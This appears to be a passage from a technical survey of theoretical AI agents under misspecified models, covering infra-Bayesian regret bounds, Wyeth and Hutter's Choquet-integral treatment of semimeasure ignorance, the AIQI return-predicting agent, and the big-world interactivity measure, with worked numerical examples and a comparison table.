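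The algorithm keeps a current forecast $\bar M$ and chooses its action probabilities $p$ by weighing reward against information. One version of the quantity it controls is

$$\min_p \max_M \Big( v_M - \mathbf{E}_{a \sim p}\big[f^{\bar M}(a)\big] - \gamma\, \mathbf{E}_{a \sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a) \to M(a))\big] \Big)$$

The first two terms are the reward guaranteed under $M$ minus the expected reward of $p$ under the forecast. The last term measures how far the forecast lies outside $M$ for the actions that are likely under $p$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. If this quantity is small, the agent's own actions will test any model under which the guaranteed reward is much higher than the agent expects to earn. Suppose the forecast is 0.4 for both arms. The guaranteed reward under the second model is 0.7, and that model differs from the forecast only about B, so $p$ has to include some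 pulls of B to keep the quantity small.

The distance is asymmetric, and it is zero whenever the model permits the forecast. For example, a forecast of exactly 0.8 for B is at distance zero from a model that allows 0.7 to 0.9. Averaging past outcomes may overestimate reward by a fixed amount per round, so the forecasts come from an algorithm that imitates a prediction market.

Appel and Kosoy apply the method to learning in episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Their regret bound over $T$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$, ignoring logarithms, while the best earlier bound was $H^2 (S A T^2)^{1/3}$. Multiplying the number of episodes by 100 divides the new bound on average regret per episode by 10 and the old one by 4.6. Still, with 100 states, 10 actions and a reward of at most 1 per step, the new bound on average regret falls below a tenth of the maximum reward only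 after about a billion episodes, ignoring constants as well as logarithms. For problems in which the model depends linearly on $Z$ unknown numbers, their bound also grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and it is proportional to $Z$, where an earlier one was proportional to $Z^2$.

Other approaches to misspecified models have stricter requirements. Some bounds add a loss at each step in proportion to the distance between the world and the nearest model. They typically require a model that is close to the world in every state, but realistic approximations are often badly wrong in some regions. Much of the earlier work on set-valued models assumes that the agent trains in an accurate simulator and needs robustness only after it leaves the simulator. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns directly from the real world. In one of their examples, a household robot uses ordinary probabilities for its own movements and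 the objects it handles, and a set of distributions for people's behaviour.

The same ranges apply in every round, which excludes the traps that AIXI's environments may contain. If one wrong pull could permanently end B's rewards, the model that guarantees 0.7 from B would be false.

### Objections to infra-Bayesianism

Worst-case choice looks too cautious. If the odd bits are 1 nine times out of ten, an agent with only the hypothesis about even bits keeps declining and gives up 0.45 on each odd bit. This is partly a fault of the class. If the class also contains the hypothesis that odd bits are 1 with probability at least 0.7, whatever the agent guesses, then an agent with low regret has to earn about 1.7 per pair. Appel and Kosoy point out that their agent's average reward will match or exceed the highest reward that any true model guarantees, so the agent takes advantage of environments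 that aren't hostile.

The agent can also put ordinary weights on partial hypotheses and use the worst case only within each one. Suppose pulling a lever gives a reward of 0.6 in normal times and 0 in a disaster, while sheltering gives 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. If one credal set covers both cases, the worst-case reward is 0 for the lever and 0.1 for sheltering, so the agent always shelters. If the agent instead gives normal times a weight of 0.95 and disaster 0.05, the expected reward is 0.57 for the lever and 0.29 for sheltering, so it pulls the lever. A hypothesis that predicts the same reward for every action doesn't affect the choice. The theory leaves designers to decide which uncertainties to express as weights and which as sets, and the agent's caution depends on that decision.

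The main argument for assuming the worst, rather than the best or something in between, is that it produces guarantees. If a hypothesis is true, the agent can count on at least the worst-case reward calculated from it. Assuming the best gives no comparable guarantee. This explains why theorists find the rule useful, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must follow it.

The mathematics is also hard to learn. Diffractor warns in the introduction that one can't read the sequence in one sitting, and a later note on that introduction calls its notation obsolete and recommends a newer one. The 2025 regret bounds need less mathematics because an action can be a complete policy for one episode, so the agent never has to update in the middle of an episode and doesn't need the pairs $(m, b)$.

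The amount of computation required is a more serious objection. The theory is meant for agents much smaller than their world, so it needs algorithms that such agents can run, but Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for episodes isn't efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Such an algorithm exists for the case where the agent can see which move its opponent made, but they consider that assumption unnatural for their purposes.

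Finally, the bound applies only if some partial hypothesis is true. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the reward that some action gives under every possible observation. Any stronger guarantee needs a constraint that holds without exception. Suppose the class contains the hypothesis that each even bit is 0 with a probability of at least 0.99, and the world is deterministic, with a 1 at every thousandth even position and a 0 at the others. The true probability of a 0 at every thousandth even position is zero, so the hypothesis is false, even though 99.9% of the even bits are 0. The bound then doesn't apply, although the agent may do well anyway.

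### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI's hypotheses can leave some probability unassigned, because they are semimeasures. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter propose treating this missing probability as ignorance rather than as a chance of death. They replace the semimeasure $\nu$ with a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. Informally, these are all the ways of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations.

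The corresponding value is a Choquet integral, which for non-negative rewards is

$$\oint f \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\, db$$

Here $f$ is the total discounted reward of a history, and $\nu(f \ge b)$ is the probability of reaching a point from which every continuation gives a total of at least $b$. For these semimeasures, the integral equals the worst-case expectation over the credal set.

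In the earlier "perilous" environment, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the missing probability means death, then with discounts of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3.

If it means ignorance, the worst continuation after the percepts stop is an endless series of the smallest possible reward. Only the rewards 1 and 2 exist in this example, so that reward is 1, and any history gives a total of at least 1. With probability 1/2, the first reward of 2 arrives and raises the guaranteed total to 1.5. With probability 1/4, a second arrives and raises it to 1.75. The integral for always taking action 2 is therefore

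$$1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac43$$

Wyeth and Hutter note only that 4/3 is higher than 2/3, but it is also higher than 1, so the agent now prefers the risky action.

If 0 is on the list of possible rewards, the worst continuation gives zero reward and the integral is 2/3 again. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations always agree when rewards are non-negative and include 0. The agent's choice can therefore depend on whether the list of possible rewards includes one that this environment never gives. But under the ignorance interpretation, the agent's preference doesn't depend on where the reward scale starts. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the two policies are worth 0 and 1/3, and the agent still prefers action 2. Under the death interpretation, the same subtraction changes the agent's preference from action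 1 to action 2.

The paper also extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function of the whole history, where continuity means roughly that the distant future matters less and less. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if the agent can collect a single undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$ at a time $t$ of its choice, waiting one more step is always better.

The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage over the death interpretation. If a program can approximate both the utility function and the semimeasure from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value and the value of the best policy from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards may be negative. The advantage is modest because approximations of AIXI need only limit-computability, which is weaker than approximability from below, and conditioning on a history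 often destroys the stronger property. Where the stronger property holds, it can help to prove that AIXI-tl converges, depending on the strength of AIXI-tl's proof system. This qualifies Leike's remark that AIXI-tl does not converge.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. The proposal also does little about false hypotheses in general, because it covers only the probability that a program fails to assign. A program that keeps printing false predictions leaves no probability unassigned, so the agent uses that program's probabilities unchanged.

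### Predicting returns instead of worlds

AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's paper, has no hypotheses about the environment. It predicts its return, the discounted sum of its future rewards, for each action it could take now. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

AIQI calculates an action's return from the rewards over a horizon of $H$ steps, so its latest $H-1$ returns are always incomplete. Kim and Lee therefore use $N$ predictors in rotation, with $N$ at least $H$. Each predictor receives the ordinary history plus the return from every $N$-th step, and that return is complete by the time the predictor is used again. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture over rules for predicting returns, and it updates its weights as AIXI does.

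Kim and Lee prove that, with probability one, the value of AIQI's policy eventually stays within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their conditions allow about one random action in 10,000 steps and require predictions that distinguish 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of 917 steps and 1,307 predictors. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this standard for every margin.

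The theorem assumes that each of these mixtures contains the true distribution of returns. This could be easier to satisfy than having the true environment in the class, since details of the world that never affect reward may not matter. But returns also depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictors. A correct rule therefore has to predict the behaviour of the agent that uses it, as Self-AIXI's hypotheses do. Kim and Lee satisfy the assumption with a reflective oracle, provided the environment is also computable with that oracle.

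AIQI also learns less than AIXI from behaviour it doesn't control. In the door and button example from Self-AIXI, suppose AIQI watches someone who presses the button only 5% of the time after going through the door. The average return from going through is then 0.05, less than the 0.1 for staying, so AIQI would stay. AIXI can learn from the same history that pressing the button gives a reward of 1, and plan to go through and press it.

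As with Thompson sampling, an agent can fall into a trap and still satisfy the guarantee. If one of two actions is fatal at every step, an agent that acts at random once in 10,000 steps on average has about a 63% chance of taking the fatal action by accident within 20,000 steps.

### Agents smaller than their world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the limits of the agent rather than its hypotheses. The environment can carry out any computation and follows the same local rule everywhere, like the Game of Life. The agent is a finite machine running in a finite region of that environment. A larger agent has more memory, but the rest of the world is still larger, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can't produce.

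They suggest that such an agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution, and they propose a measure of this ability called interactivity:

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and behaviour includes inputs and outputs. An agent that repeats one action in an unchanging world scores near zero, because its future is simple. An agent that behaves randomly also scores near zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score well, an agent must have a future that is complicated but predictable from its past.

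Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable interactivity has upper and lower bounds that depend on the agent's capacity. In practice they replace program length with prediction error, and score an agent by how much lower its errors are when it keeps learning than when its predictor is frozen. They prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure, which follows almost directly from the definition, since the two sets of errors are then identical and the score is zero. Stopping may still be reasonable for an agent that maximizes reward, for example once it has found a lever that always gives the maximum reward.

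In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions and tries to keep its interactivity high. Interactivity collapsed in deep networks with a standard nonlinearity, while deep linear networks sustained it and scored higher with more layers.

Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the link between interactivity and useful behaviour is speculative. They suggest that an agent with high interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximises reward, but they don't prove it. By the program-length definition, an agent that replays a stored recording of 1,000 random bits scores close to 1,000 bits, even though it doesn't adapt to anything.

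### What has to be true for each guarantee

| Approach | What must be true | What then follows |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian bounds (Appel and Kosoy) | Some model's constraints hold after every history, and the same constraints apply in each round | Average reward approaches at least the best promise of any true model |
| Ignorance in place of death (Wyeth and Hutter) | The true probabilities lie in the credal set that the agent's mixture defines | Expected reward is at least the Choquet value |
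| AIQI (Kim and Lee) | Every predictor's class contains the true distribution of the agent's own returns | Value from the current history onwards ends up within a chosen margin of the best |
| Big world analysis (Lewandowski and colleagues) | The agent is a finite part of a world that can run any computation | Capacity limits interactivity, with no guarantee about reward |

Of the three approaches that guarantee reward, only the infra-Bayesian bounds combine learning with hypotheses that are true but incomplete. AIQI has a stronger guarantee, since it compares the agent with the best possible policy rather than with the reward a hypothesis guarantees, but it requires a complete and correct account of returns. Wyeth and Hutter's condition is hard to satisfy, because AIXI's mixture leaves only part of its probability unassigned, and the true world may differ from the mixture in the part that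 is assigned.

In all four approaches, the agent's objective depends only on its own history of actions and observations, so none of them solves the problem of an agent whose goal refers to diamonds. Partial hypotheses might help, because AIXI-atomic could keep a direct account of the atoms in its laboratory, leave the results of quantum experiments open, and go on making ordinary diamond. This would require extending the theory to hypotheses about objects and to goals that refer to those objects. The simulator hypothesis would also remain in the class, and the agent could expect more reward under it wherever predicting the quantum results brings extra reward.
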